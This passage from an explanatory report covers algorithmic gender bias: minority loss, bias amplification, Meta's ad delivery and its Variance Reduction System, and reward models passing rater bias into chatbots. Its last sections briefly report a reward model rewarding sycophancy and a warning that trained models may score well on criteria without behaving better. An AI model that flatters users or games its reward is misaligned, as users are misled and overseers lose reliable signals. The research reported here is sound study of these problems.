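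Rarity also affects the order in which a system learns. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits the quantity that training minimises into a majority part and a minority part, *L* = *L*₁ + *L*₀. Each training step moves the model's weights in the direction that reduces *L* fastest. When *L*₀ is tiny, this is almost the direction that reduces *L*₁ fastest, so training goes almost as it would if the minority did not exist.

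Under certain conditions, each solution that ignores the minority provably has a nearby counterpart that takes it into account. The rarer the minority, the closer together the two solutions can be. Training can move very slowly from the first to the second because the objective hardly changes between them. A developer who watches only the total objective may well conclude that training has finished.

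Bachoc and colleagues used the census records again in an experiment where the minority was high-earning women, who made up 3% of the training set. After the system had reached 90% accuracy overall, it needed 416% more training to reach 90% on these women. If the first stage took 10 passes through the data, the second took about 42 more. In a separate test on pictures with one very rare category, the extra training ranged from 450% for a small network to 145% for the largest. They recommend larger networks and longer training, which both take more computing time, but warn that very large models can pick up spurious correlations.

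Removing 80% of the women from the census data barely changed the gap. This is consistent with the effect of averaging, which hurts a small group only if what works for the majority works badly for that group. If the same facts predict high income in both sexes, a model trained mostly on men will do reasonably well on women. The minority in the experiment by Bachoc and colleagues was also narrower than women as a whole. Only 11% of the women in the census data were high earners, against 31% of the men, so a system could predict low income for women by default and usually be right.

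A worst-group objective deals with the averaging directly. Instead of the average, training minimises the larger of the two groups' errors:

minimise max(*e*ₘ, *e*f)

In the example, this selects model B because its worst error rate is 4%, compared with 20% for model A. Model B makes only two more errors per 1,000 people overall, but errors for men double from 18 to 36. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how an error affects the person.

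A worst-group objective also requires the developer to know each person's gender during training, even if the finished system never receives it. If the smaller group has only a few dozen members, its measured error depends partly on chance. A very large model may memorise every training example, so that both groups' training errors are near zero and the objective has nothing left to correct. The objective measures errors against the labels, so it does not correct prejudice in them.

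### How the safest guess exaggerates a pattern

Suppose women appear in 67% of the cooking pictures in a training set, and a system has to label the cook as a woman or a man in new pictures that are too blurred to tell. If it always chooses "woman", it will be right 67% of the time. If it chooses "woman" for a random 67% of the pictures and "man" for the rest, it will be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). An objective that rewards correct labels therefore favours choosing "woman" every time.

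If a share *u* of the pictures is ambiguous and the system gets all the others right, then:

predicted share of women = *p* + *u* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true share. With *p* at 67% and half the pictures ambiguous, the system reports women in about 84% of them. Researchers call this bias amplification, because the system's answers are more lopsided than its training data.

Gendered Innovations' *Machine Learning*, a Stanford case study from about 2018, reported that Google Translate defaulted to "he" because the word was twice as common as "she" on the web. As a result, it used "he" even when translating texts about women.

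The cooking figures come from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, an early and influential study of amplification. They trained a system on photographs of 212 human activities to name both the activity and the person doing it. For each activity they calculated a bias score:

*b*(cooking, woman) = pictures of women cooking ÷ pictures of women or men cooking

Amplification is the score in the system's predictions minus the score in the training data. For cooking, it was 84% minus 67%, or 17 percentage points. The average across all activities was 5 points, and activities that were already very lopsided tended to become more so. Only 46% of activities showed any amplification, so cooking was not typical. A second system, which named objects in pictures, had an average amplification of 3.6 points. It exaggerated the links between women and kitchen utensils and between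 men and computer keyboards.

Zhao and colleagues then required the share of women in the predictions for each activity to stay within five percentage points of their share in the training data. Their program labelled a batch of pictures, counted the results, adjusted the scores of combinations that came up too often, and repeated this up to 100 times. On new pictures, these constraints reduced average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 24.14% to 24.01% for activities and from 45.40% to 45.38% for objects.

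The constraints barely reduced accuracy, but women still made up 80% of the cooks in the corrected predictions. The method also needs a large batch of cases, and the answer for one picture can depend on the others in its batch. That would be hard to defend if the pictures were job applicants. Even removing all the amplification would only have brought the share back to 67%. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) makes the general point that removing amplification leaves whatever bias the training data already contained.

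### What later studies of amplification found

Safe guessing explains only part of the amplification. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) found amplification in a system's probabilities as well as its final answers, for most of the activities with a gender bias. If safe guessing were the only cause, the probabilities would still be right on average, at about 67% for a woman in a cooking picture, and only the final answers would be skewed.

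Balancing the training data did not remove the bias either. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), researchers trained systems to recognise objects and actions without asking them to identify anyone's gender. They balanced the data so that each object or action appeared equally often with women and with men, but the systems still amplified gender bias as much as before. The likely reason is that photographs contain many other details that correlate with gender, which researchers can't balance because they aren't labelled.

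Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided such hidden details by using an artificial task. They inverted some pictures of objects and treated "inverted" and "not inverted" as the two groups, so they could set the exact link between group and object. Models trained on balanced data did not amplify bias. Amplification appeared when the link was partial, and mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the object. By analogy, a system that recognises a person's apparent gender more easily than their activity may use gender to predict the activity.

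Hall and colleagues also found that very small and very large models amplified bias more than those in between. The training setting with the least amplification did not give the highest accuracy, so a developer may have to accept lower accuracy to reduce amplification.

*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) tested image generators on a set of portraits in which 58% of the people were women. The basic generator produced women in about the same proportion, while deeper ones, with more stages of processing, produced a higher proportion. A generator with as many adjustable numbers as a deep one but fewer stages behaved much like the basic one. Bachoc and colleagues' advice to use a larger network could therefore help with one problem and worsen another, depending on how the developer enlarges it.

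Simple models can also amplify disparities. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a basic statistical model trained on American criminal-risk records produced a racial disparity about 21% larger than the one in its data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automatic scoring for pupils who are learning English, links amplification to minimising average error. When few of the training answers come from these pupils, a system with this objective may treat the phrasing of high-scoring native speakers as a sign of knowledge. The study's remedy is to create more training examples, which addresses the shortage without changing the objective.

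Developers still cannot reliably calculate in advance which remedy will work. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, describes current practice as trial and error. Developers measure bias in a finished model, then try adding examples, giving some examples more weight or imposing constraints. They have no theory for working out which change to the data would produce the result they want, so each attempt may require retraining the model.

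## Why do job adverts reach men and women unequally, and did Meta's correction work?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs an advertising system that can show a job advert mostly to men even when the employer wants to reach everybody. Under a 2022 settlement with the US government, Meta gave the system a second objective, intended to offset the unequal effects of the first.

An advertiser first chooses the kinds of people it would like to reach, which is called targeting. Meta's algorithms then choose who within that audience sees the advert, which is called delivery. Early criticism concerned targeting. In 2018 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook was letting employers aim job adverts at men only. Employers no longer have that option, because the gender setting for job, housing and finance adverts changes to all genders, according to Meta's documentation for developers.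 Delivery can still be unequal because it depends on an auction.

### How the auction works

Meta runs an auction each time it has a chance to show somebody an advert. All the adverts aimed at that person compete, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

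The bid reflects how much the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to click. The quality score rates the advert's picture and text. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for each person on their behalf. Meta's machine learning therefore controls all three numbers, and the advertiser does not see them.

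Suppose an employer's advert has a bid of 50 cents per click, an estimated action rate of 2% and a quality score of 1.0. Its total value is 50 × 0.02 + 1.0 = 2.0, and this is the same for men and women. The competition is not the same:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's total value | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Best rival's total value | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Does the job advert appear? | Yes | No |

Only men see the job advert because of a price effect. Meta's system values the advert equally for men and women, but other companies offer more for women's attention.

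Predicted clicks can produce the same result without any difference in price. Suppose the best rival advert is worth 1.8 for everybody, but Meta predicts that women will click on the job advert only 1% of the time. The job advert's value is still 2.0 for men but falls to 50 × 0.01 + 1.0 = 1.5 for women, so again only men see it. In practice, bids and predictions vary from person to person, so the audience is usually skewed towards men rather than entirely male.

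More data would correct the second case only if the prediction for women were wrong. If women do click half as often, even a perfect predictor will give the advert a lower value for them. The price effect does not depend on prediction error. By the unlimited-data test, the fault is therefore in the objective, at least for an employer who wants good applicants of both sexes. A click is a proxy for interest in the job, but a poor one for the ability to do it. The auction may still serve Meta's aim of selling advertising space.

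### Evidence for the two effects

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence of the price effect. In 191 countries, they ran a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that they meant to be gender-neutral. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Predicted clicks are an unlikely explanation, because the women who saw the advert were more likely than the men to click on it. But advertisers pay more to reach women, especially younger women, whom many companies want as customers. A system designed to get the most out of a fixed budget will therefore show the advert to more men.

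The effect of predictions is harder to isolate, because outsiders cannot see them. An advert may reach mostly men because more men were online that day or because rivals were spending heavily on women. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, got around this by running different adverts side by side, with the same audience and budget. Anything that affects two adverts equally drops out of the comparison:

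women's share of advert A − women's share of advert B = effect of whatever differs between A and B

Ali and colleagues used the paired-advert method on job adverts. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, even though the researchers had specified the same audience for both.

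Users' reactions might explain some of that difference, since the system learns from whether people click. To test this, Ali and colleagues made the pictures in some adverts almost completely transparent, so that software could read them but people could not see them. The adverts with stereotypically male pictures still went to more men than those with stereotypically female ones. Since users could not have been reacting to the pictures, the difference must have come from Facebook's automated reading of them.

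The paired method can't detect the price effect. If rivals outbid both adverts for women, both lose women, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the effect. Two copies of the advert in the first example would each reach only men, yet the pair would look fair. Paired adverts are good evidence of how a platform treats one job compared with another, but an equal result doesn't show that women see as many job adverts as men.

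Jobs in forestry and supermarkets also call for different qualifications, and a platform could argue that its audiences reflect this. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, removed that explanation by comparing adverts from different employers for jobs that require much the same qualifications. They advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, a grocery service with a larger share of women. They also paired software engineers at Nvidia with software engineers at Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer with sales staff at a jeweller. Facebook's audiences were skewed in the same direction as the existing workforces, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

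A later paper suggests how Facebook could have learned this. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, explain that Meta's predictions draw on a user's past interactions with an organisation and on those of similar users. If mostly men have followed Domino's pages or applied for its jobs, the system may predict that other men will be interested too. Their experiment, which concerned race, paired adverts for for-profit colleges, which have historically recruited more Black students, with adverts for comparable public ones. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' adverts to relatively more Black users, a statistically significant difference for two of the three pairs.

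Some of the most lopsided audiences were for real vacancies that the campaign group Global Witness posted on Facebook without choosing an audience by sex. Men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic advert and 75% for the pilot advert, while women made up 95% for the nursery nurse advert and 77% for the psychologist advert. These figures combine the effects of price and predictions. Price alone could hardly explain them, because the higher price of reaching women would push every audience towards men, and two of the four audiences were mostly women.

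### The settlement as a second objective

The US Department of Justice sued Meta over its housing adverts in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, records a civil penalty of $115,054, the highest that the Fair Housing Act then allowed. Meta also had to stop using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. Meta called this system the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

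The settlement covers only housing. Meta chose to extend VRS to job and credit adverts, and Meta (2023) described the aim as an audience that "more closely reflects the eligible targeted audience". To turn this into something a computer can pursue, the parties needed a formula. Imana and colleagues set it out in their 2025 evaluation. It compares two sets of shares:

- The eligible ratio is each sex's share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that the targeted audience received in the previous 30 days.
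- The delivery ratio is each sex's share of the views of this particular advert.

The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − delivered share of men| + |eligible share of women − delivered share of women|)

If the eligible ratio is 0.5 for each sex, and men receive 0.4 of the advert's views and women 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. This variance is different from the statistical one, which measures spread.

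The Department of Justice and Meta then agreed on how many housing adverts had to stay below a given variance. The targets were looser for race, which Meta has to estimate, than for gender, which users report themselves:

| Views of the advert | Gender variance up to 10% | Gender variance up to 5% | Race variance up to 10% | Race variance up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
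| At least 1,000 | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

VRS tries to meet these targets by changing the bid. While a housing, job or credit advert is running, the system regularly measures its variance, and a machine-learning module then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. In the first example, the advert could not reach women because the best competing advert had a total value of 2.5. Multiplying the bid for women by 1.6 raises it from 50 to 80 cents and the advert's total value to 2.6, which is enough to win. A higher bid can also make up for a low click prediction, so VRS works against both causes of the skew.

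The module uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's gender. VRS can therefore reduce the disparity only if that summary contains clues to gender. The same kind of clues let a hiring model reproduce prejudice after its designers have deleted the gender field.

### What the formula leaves out

VRS adds a second objective to the first, and the second has its own gaps. Imana and colleagues mainly criticise the formula for counting views instead of people. If 100 men see an advert once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero when the eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, even though a hundred times as many men have heard about the job. The system can therefore meet its target by repeatedly showing an advert to the same few women.

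The baseline is also questionable, because it includes any imbalance in Meta's past delivery. Suppose an audience contains 500 men and 500 women, but the women received 60% of all adverts in the past month. The eligible ratio is then 0.4 to 0.6, and an advert whose views are split equally between men and women has a variance of 0.1. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies based on the same research, recommends goals that do not depend on earlier delivery.

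Ebadolahi also points out that VRS does not protect people against discrimination on a combination of characteristics. It measures variance separately for gender and race, so an advert can pass both tests while excluding a whole group. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of White women, White men, Black women and Black men, who all see adverts in general equally often. If White women receive half of one advert's views and Black men the other half, both variances are zero even though no Black woman has seen it.

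The coverage targets count an advert with 1,000 views the same as one with a million, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest ones alone. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using nearly 33,000 American political adverts from 2024, which had 1.3 billion views in total. One of the targets for race lets 19% of adverts exceed the limit. If Meta picked these at random, about 19% of views would escape correction, but if it picked the largest, 79% would. The corresponding gender target exempts only 8.3% of adverts, but they found a similar pattern for all the targets.

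This calculation shows what the settlement permits, not whether Meta has spared its biggest customers, and job adverts may differ in size from political ones. Setting separate targets for small and large campaigns would be a simple remedy, and Imana and colleagues recommend something similar.

The settlement also allows levelling down, which means making two groups equal by giving the better-off group less without giving the other group more. If 600 men and 400 women see an advert, a system could equalise the numbers by showing it to 200 fewer men, with no gain for women. The formula measures only shares, so this would score the same as reaching an equal split by showing the advert to more women.

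### Testing VRS on real adverts

Imana and colleagues wanted to compare the same advert with and without VRS. Meta doesn't let advertisers switch VRS on or off directly, but labelling an advert as housing turns it on. Leaving the label off a real housing advert would break Meta's rules, so they used six adverts for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They labelled one copy of each as housing and left the other unlabelled. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

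The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Unlike the earlier paired adverts, the two copies of each advert had to go to separate audiences, because otherwise they would have bid against each other. The copies could therefore have faced different competition, so the researchers repeated every comparison on three audiences to reduce the role of chance. Six adverts, three audiences and separate runs for gender and race made 36 pairs.

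For race, VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. For gender, there was little to correct. The variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, and VRS reduced it further in only some cases. The experiment therefore gives much weaker evidence about gender than about race. An advert for mechanics, with an audience like the one Global Witness found, would have been a harder test.

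Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the adverts that had VRS. This is another weakness in the measurement, because it assumes that VRS works, which is part of what they were testing. Meta could match only some of the people on the researchers' lists to real accounts, and the matched audiences were about 45% male and 55% female. The estimated eligible ratio was the same, which is a partial check and suggests that the circular assumption did little to distort the estimate.

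The correction came at a cost. On average, adverts with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12% higher. Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable, as the first example shows. Suppose an employer has $6 to spend, each view reaches a new person, and the employer pays what the best rival offered, which is 1.5 cents for a man and 2.5 cents for a woman:

| How the employer spends $6 | Men | Women | Total |
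|---|---|---|---|
| On the cheapest views | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| On equal numbers of men and women | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| In equal amounts on men and women | 200 | 120 | 320 |

Reaching equal numbers of men and women cuts the total audience by a quarter, but 150 women see a job advert that no woman would otherwise have seen. A smaller audience can therefore be acceptable if the group that was missing out gains from the change.

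In the experiment, VRS often did not help the group with less access. Imana and colleagues examined the hair-product advert, which normally went mainly to women, so men were the group with less access. In all three gender comparisons, VRS reduced the numbers of both women and men who saw the advert. In one of the three race comparisons, it reduced the numbers of both Black and White users. This is worse than levelling down, since even the group that VRS was supposed to help ended up with less. The sample is small and covers one product unrelated to employment, but it shows that the risk in the settlement's terms is real.

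### Does VRS work for job adverts?

Because Meta extended VRS to job adverts voluntarily, the legal targets do not apply to them. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product advert again under different labels. They measured the share of its audience that was Black:

| Label | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
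| Housing | 43–44% |

The target share for VRS should have been about 42%. Labelling the advert as housing brought its share close to that, but labelling it as employment or credit moved the share only a little and left the variance above the 10% limit for housing. Meta seems to apply a more lenient standard where no court is enforcing one, but it has not published its targets for job adverts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system is missing them or meeting very loose ones.

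This test measured race, and on only one advert. It is still unclear whether VRS makes job adverts reach men and women more equally. The result for race gives some reason to doubt that it does. A paired test using real job adverts with a strong gender skew could answer the question fairly cheaply.

### Splitting the budget

To find out whether the loss of reach was necessary, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler correction. They split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under VRS. They repeated this 36 times. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

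A difference in the price of reaching men and women cannot explain that result. In the $6 example, switching from equal numbers to equal spending cuts the number of women from 150 to 120. If women still gained in the experiment, VRS was probably losing views for some other reason, which supports Imana and colleagues' conclusion that the extra cost comes from Meta's design.

Splitting the budget equally is also only a partial solution. Adverts for women no longer compete with adverts for men for the same money, so a low click prediction can no longer push women out of the campaign. But the price effect remains. In the example, women make up 120 of 320 viewers, or 37.5%. Against an even baseline, that is a variance of 12.5%, which would fail the settlement's 10% test. Imana and colleagues caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of views, and they offer the method as a benchmark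 that VRS should beat.

Meta no longer allows separate job campaigns for men and women, because employers could use them to exclude women. The same rule prevents an employer from paying extra to reach the women whom the auction leaves out. Meta could divide the employer's budget between men and women itself, as it already divides budgets for other purposes, and Imana and colleagues think this would take little engineering.

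They also suggest letting users turn off relevance prediction for job, housing and credit adverts while keeping it for ordinary products. That would remove the effect of predicted clicks for anyone who chose it, but it would not change the higher price of showing adverts to women.

### Who checks the correction?

The settlement put Meta under more outside checking than most companies face. The consulting firm Guidehouse was named independent reviewer, and a court has the final word on disputes about what information Meta must provide, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, which announced the targets in January 2023. Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024. The department expected VRS to reduce the disparities substantially.

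According to Imana and colleagues, however, the reviewer, Guidehouse, mainly repeats Meta's calculations. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the department's consent, and pays it. Every four months Guidehouse receives totals for each advert, recalculates the variance, and compares the results with the targets. It runs no test adverts and receives no figures on cost, and Meta adds random noise to the data to protect users' privacy. Guidehouse can therefore confirm that Meta's own figures meet the targets, but it cannot detect that adverts are reaching fewer people for the same money. Researchers found this with a total advertising budget of $1,440 and no special access.

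This was partly a failure of oversight, but more frequent reports of the same kind would not have helped. The reviewer was checking the system against the formula, which leaves out how many people hear about a home or a job.

### The Dutch and French findings

Authorities in Europe instead looked at who saw the adverts. Between 2022 and 2023, Global Witness repeated its test in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. In Anadolu Agency's October 2026 interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, explained that Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and paid Facebook to show them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports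 that men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated on the grounds of gender. According to *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025), the central finding was that Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute did not find any.

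The Institute's reasoning did not depend on Meta's intent, because indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute held that showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal-treatment law and that the Global Witness research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination. The firm says Meta then had to refute that presumption and failed to do so. American law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, which requires a platform to justify an unequal outcome whatever caused it.

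Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, it acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender along with age, interests and location. MediaLaws adds that Meta did not rebut the argument that this could promote stereotypes. The auction formula contains no term for gender, but gender can still affect the estimated action rate. Meta's standard public reply is that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, which does not explain how the adverts are delivered.

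The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to counteract it. This makes it less important whether Meta intended the skew. Meta may never have wanted mechanics' adverts to go to men, but researchers had published evidence of such skews in 2019, three years before the Global Witness tests. By then the skew was a known side effect, so Meta was responsible for checking for it.

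The French equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the body found indirect discrimination based on sex because Meta's system treats Facebook users differently according to their gender. According to a copy of the story on LexisNexis, the body recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

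That deadline passed in January 2026. When Anadolu Agency covered both cases again in October, it mentioned the deadline but no response from Meta. Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent, the first time a large technology company in Europe was held to account under a national equal-treatment law. Neither finding prescribes a formula like the one in the American settlement, so Meta could choose its own method. But it would have to show that the method changes who sees the adverts, and reducing variance might not be enough.

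In the United States, the court's oversight of VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta still had special rules for employment, housing and finance adverts in early September. Those rules apply to advertisers, so they do not show whether VRS still adjusts bids or how strictly. Outsiders could find out by repeating the paired test, if Meta still lets them label a shampoo advert as a housing advert.

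## How does gender bias pass from human ratings into language models?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of which answers are better. If those people favour answers that fit gender stereotypes, a reward model trained on their ratings can learn that preference and pass it on to the chatbot, though nobody wrote it into the objective. Reward models also carry over associations from the text they were first trained on, and it is still unclear how much of the bias comes from each source.

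### From comparisons to scores

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the training in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Finally, they train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The raters can be people or other language models.

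Most reward models give each answer a single number and use the Bradley–Terry formula, a rule from 1952 that links scores to comparisons. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

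Suppose a user asks whether their friend Anna should apply for a job as a nurse or an electrician, and nothing in the description favours either. A third of the raters choose "nurse" 80% of the time, while the rest choose each answer equally often. As a result, 60% of the ratings favour "nurse", and the reward model fits them by scoring "nurse" about 0.41 higher than "electrician".

The final stage can enlarge this preference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the result of ideal training:

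new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* is larger when the penalty for changing the language model is weaker. If the model originally recommended the two jobs equally often, it will recommend nursing 60% of the time when *β* is 1, 77% when it is 3 and 88% when it is 5. A leaning among a third of the raters can therefore lead the model to recommend nursing almost nine times out of ten, much as an image classifier exaggerates the share of women among cooks.

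### A wrong target and too little checking

The developers want an answer that a careful person would approve after thinking about how it treats women and men. That judgement is too costly to get for every answer, so the reward model extrapolates from a sample. Amodei and colleagues expected weak oversight and a wrong objective to overlap in this way.

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random errors by individual raters, which tend to cancel out in a large sample, but it does not remove a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this argument about stress, which could skew the judgements of raters working under the same conditions in the same direction. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, without data, and does not concern gender, but the argument also applies to prejudice. More ratings of Anna's case from raters who share a prejudice would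 only reproduce it more exactly, as would more reviews from prejudiced managers.

More careful rating might not help much either. Raters see two answers about Anna, and recommending nursing to her may look sensible. The bias appears only when somebody compares the answer about her with the one about an otherwise identical Adam, a comparison the usual procedure never includes.

### What happens when the ratings become more stereotyped?

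Gaebler and colleagues traced a bias of known size from the ratings to the finished language model. In their task, the model reads a description of a person and recommends one of two job openings. Women hold at least 90% of the jobs in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's. A model that ignores the name makes stereotyped recommendations 50% of the time, because it picks the same job for both names and that job fits the stereotype for only one of them.

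The researchers used three openly downloadable language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each ranked possible answers according to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave. Between 52% and 58% of these preferences already fitted the stereotype. The researchers then flipped each of the others with probability *q*:

stereotyped share after flipping = *s* + *q* × (1 − *s*)

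Here *s* is the share before flipping. If *s* is 55%, a *q* of 0.4 raises the share to 73%, and a *q* of 1 makes every preference stereotyped.

They trained five ordinary reward models on 400 of these altered comparisons, which covered 200 descriptions. Each reward model then chose between two prepared answers for 1,000 new descriptions, again with both names. The researchers trained the language models on the 2,000 chosen answers and 210 general examples, then tested them on up to 200 more descriptions.

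As *q* increased, the share of stereotyped recommendations from GPT-OSS rose substantially, and the other two models showed a similar pattern. The bias also spread to film recommendations, though the job training contained no films. The researchers used an old set of viewers' ratings to build 100 pairs of films, each matching a film that women had rated relatively highly with one that men had. They asked the models which film a friend with a given name would enjoy. The models trained on biased job preferences also relied more on the gender of the name in this test, so they had learned something broader than a link between women and particular jobs.

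Scores on general knowledge and on following instructions did not consistently decline as *q* rose, so a developer who watched only those scores would have had no warning.

### Rewards built from explicit criteria

Gaebler and colleagues also tested a reward model that people can read. They turned the constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. A language model scored every answer on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to the altered preferences, yet the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little, even at the highest levels of bias.

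As in the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, the criteria probably give bias few ways to enter. One criterion measures whether an answer depends on the person's demographic details. The grader gets a new answer to the prompt with those details removed and judges how much the two answers differ. The score reflects the size of the difference but not which sex benefits, so no weight on this criterion can directly reward "nurse" for women and "electrician" for men. Some bias could still get through if other criteria correlated with stereotyped answers.

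Readable weights also help developers spot mistakes. The weights fitted to Gemma's preferences rewarded sycophancy (adjusting an assessment to what the user wants to hear), although the constitution discourages it. The researchers saw this and added a penalty, which made the trained models less sensitive to users' opinions. The fault would have been harder to find in an ordinary reward model, which produces only a total score.

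The comparison between the two kinds of reward is imperfect. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job comparisons, any of which could be flipped. The criteria-based ones trained on 200, plus about 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects, which probably diluted the bias. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

The preferences came from language models, so the experiment shows what happens to biased ratings once they are collected, but does not measure how biased human raters are. Training was also weaker than in many real systems, because the language models only copied answers chosen from a fixed set. Gaebler and colleagues warn that stronger training might produce models that score well on the criteria without behaving better.

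### Can the bias grow without altered ratings?

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested a leading reward model without adding any bias to it. They had it score identical answers to two versions of a prompt that differed only in gender. In 73.8% of comparisons, the answer scored higher when the prompt mentioned a man.

This figure sounds worse than it is. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that goes to every answer about a man cancels out. The trouble starts when the prompt's gender changes which answer scores best, as in these invented scores:

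| | Warm, reassuring answer | Short, direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions a woman | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt mentions a man | 4 | 5 |

Both answers score higher for the man. That difference alone would do no harm, but training on these scores teaches the model to reassure women and give men direct advice.

To test whether this happens in practice, Demir and colleagues first trained a small language model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. The model treated groups almost identically but was not very helpful. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from the reward model, using prompts where gender or race should have made no difference. Its answers became more helpful but also depended more on the person's group.

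They compared this ordinary training with four methods meant to limit the effect. Ordinary training produced the largest gap in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Other language models, used as judges, also rated it lowest for giving consistent advice and tone, assuming equal ability, and avoiding irrelevant remarks about a person's group. These results combine gender with race and come from one small model and one reward model, so the effect on gender alone could be larger or smaller.

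The most successful of the four methods swaps the gendered words in one person's answer, scores both versions under the same prompt, and penalises any difference in their average scores. The raters could not make this comparison. All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it.

### Do better reward models have less gender bias?

Developers can choose a ready-made reward model using RewardBench, a standard benchmark that ranks such models on chat, reasoning and safety. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models that can score answers and studied five highly ranked ones in detail.

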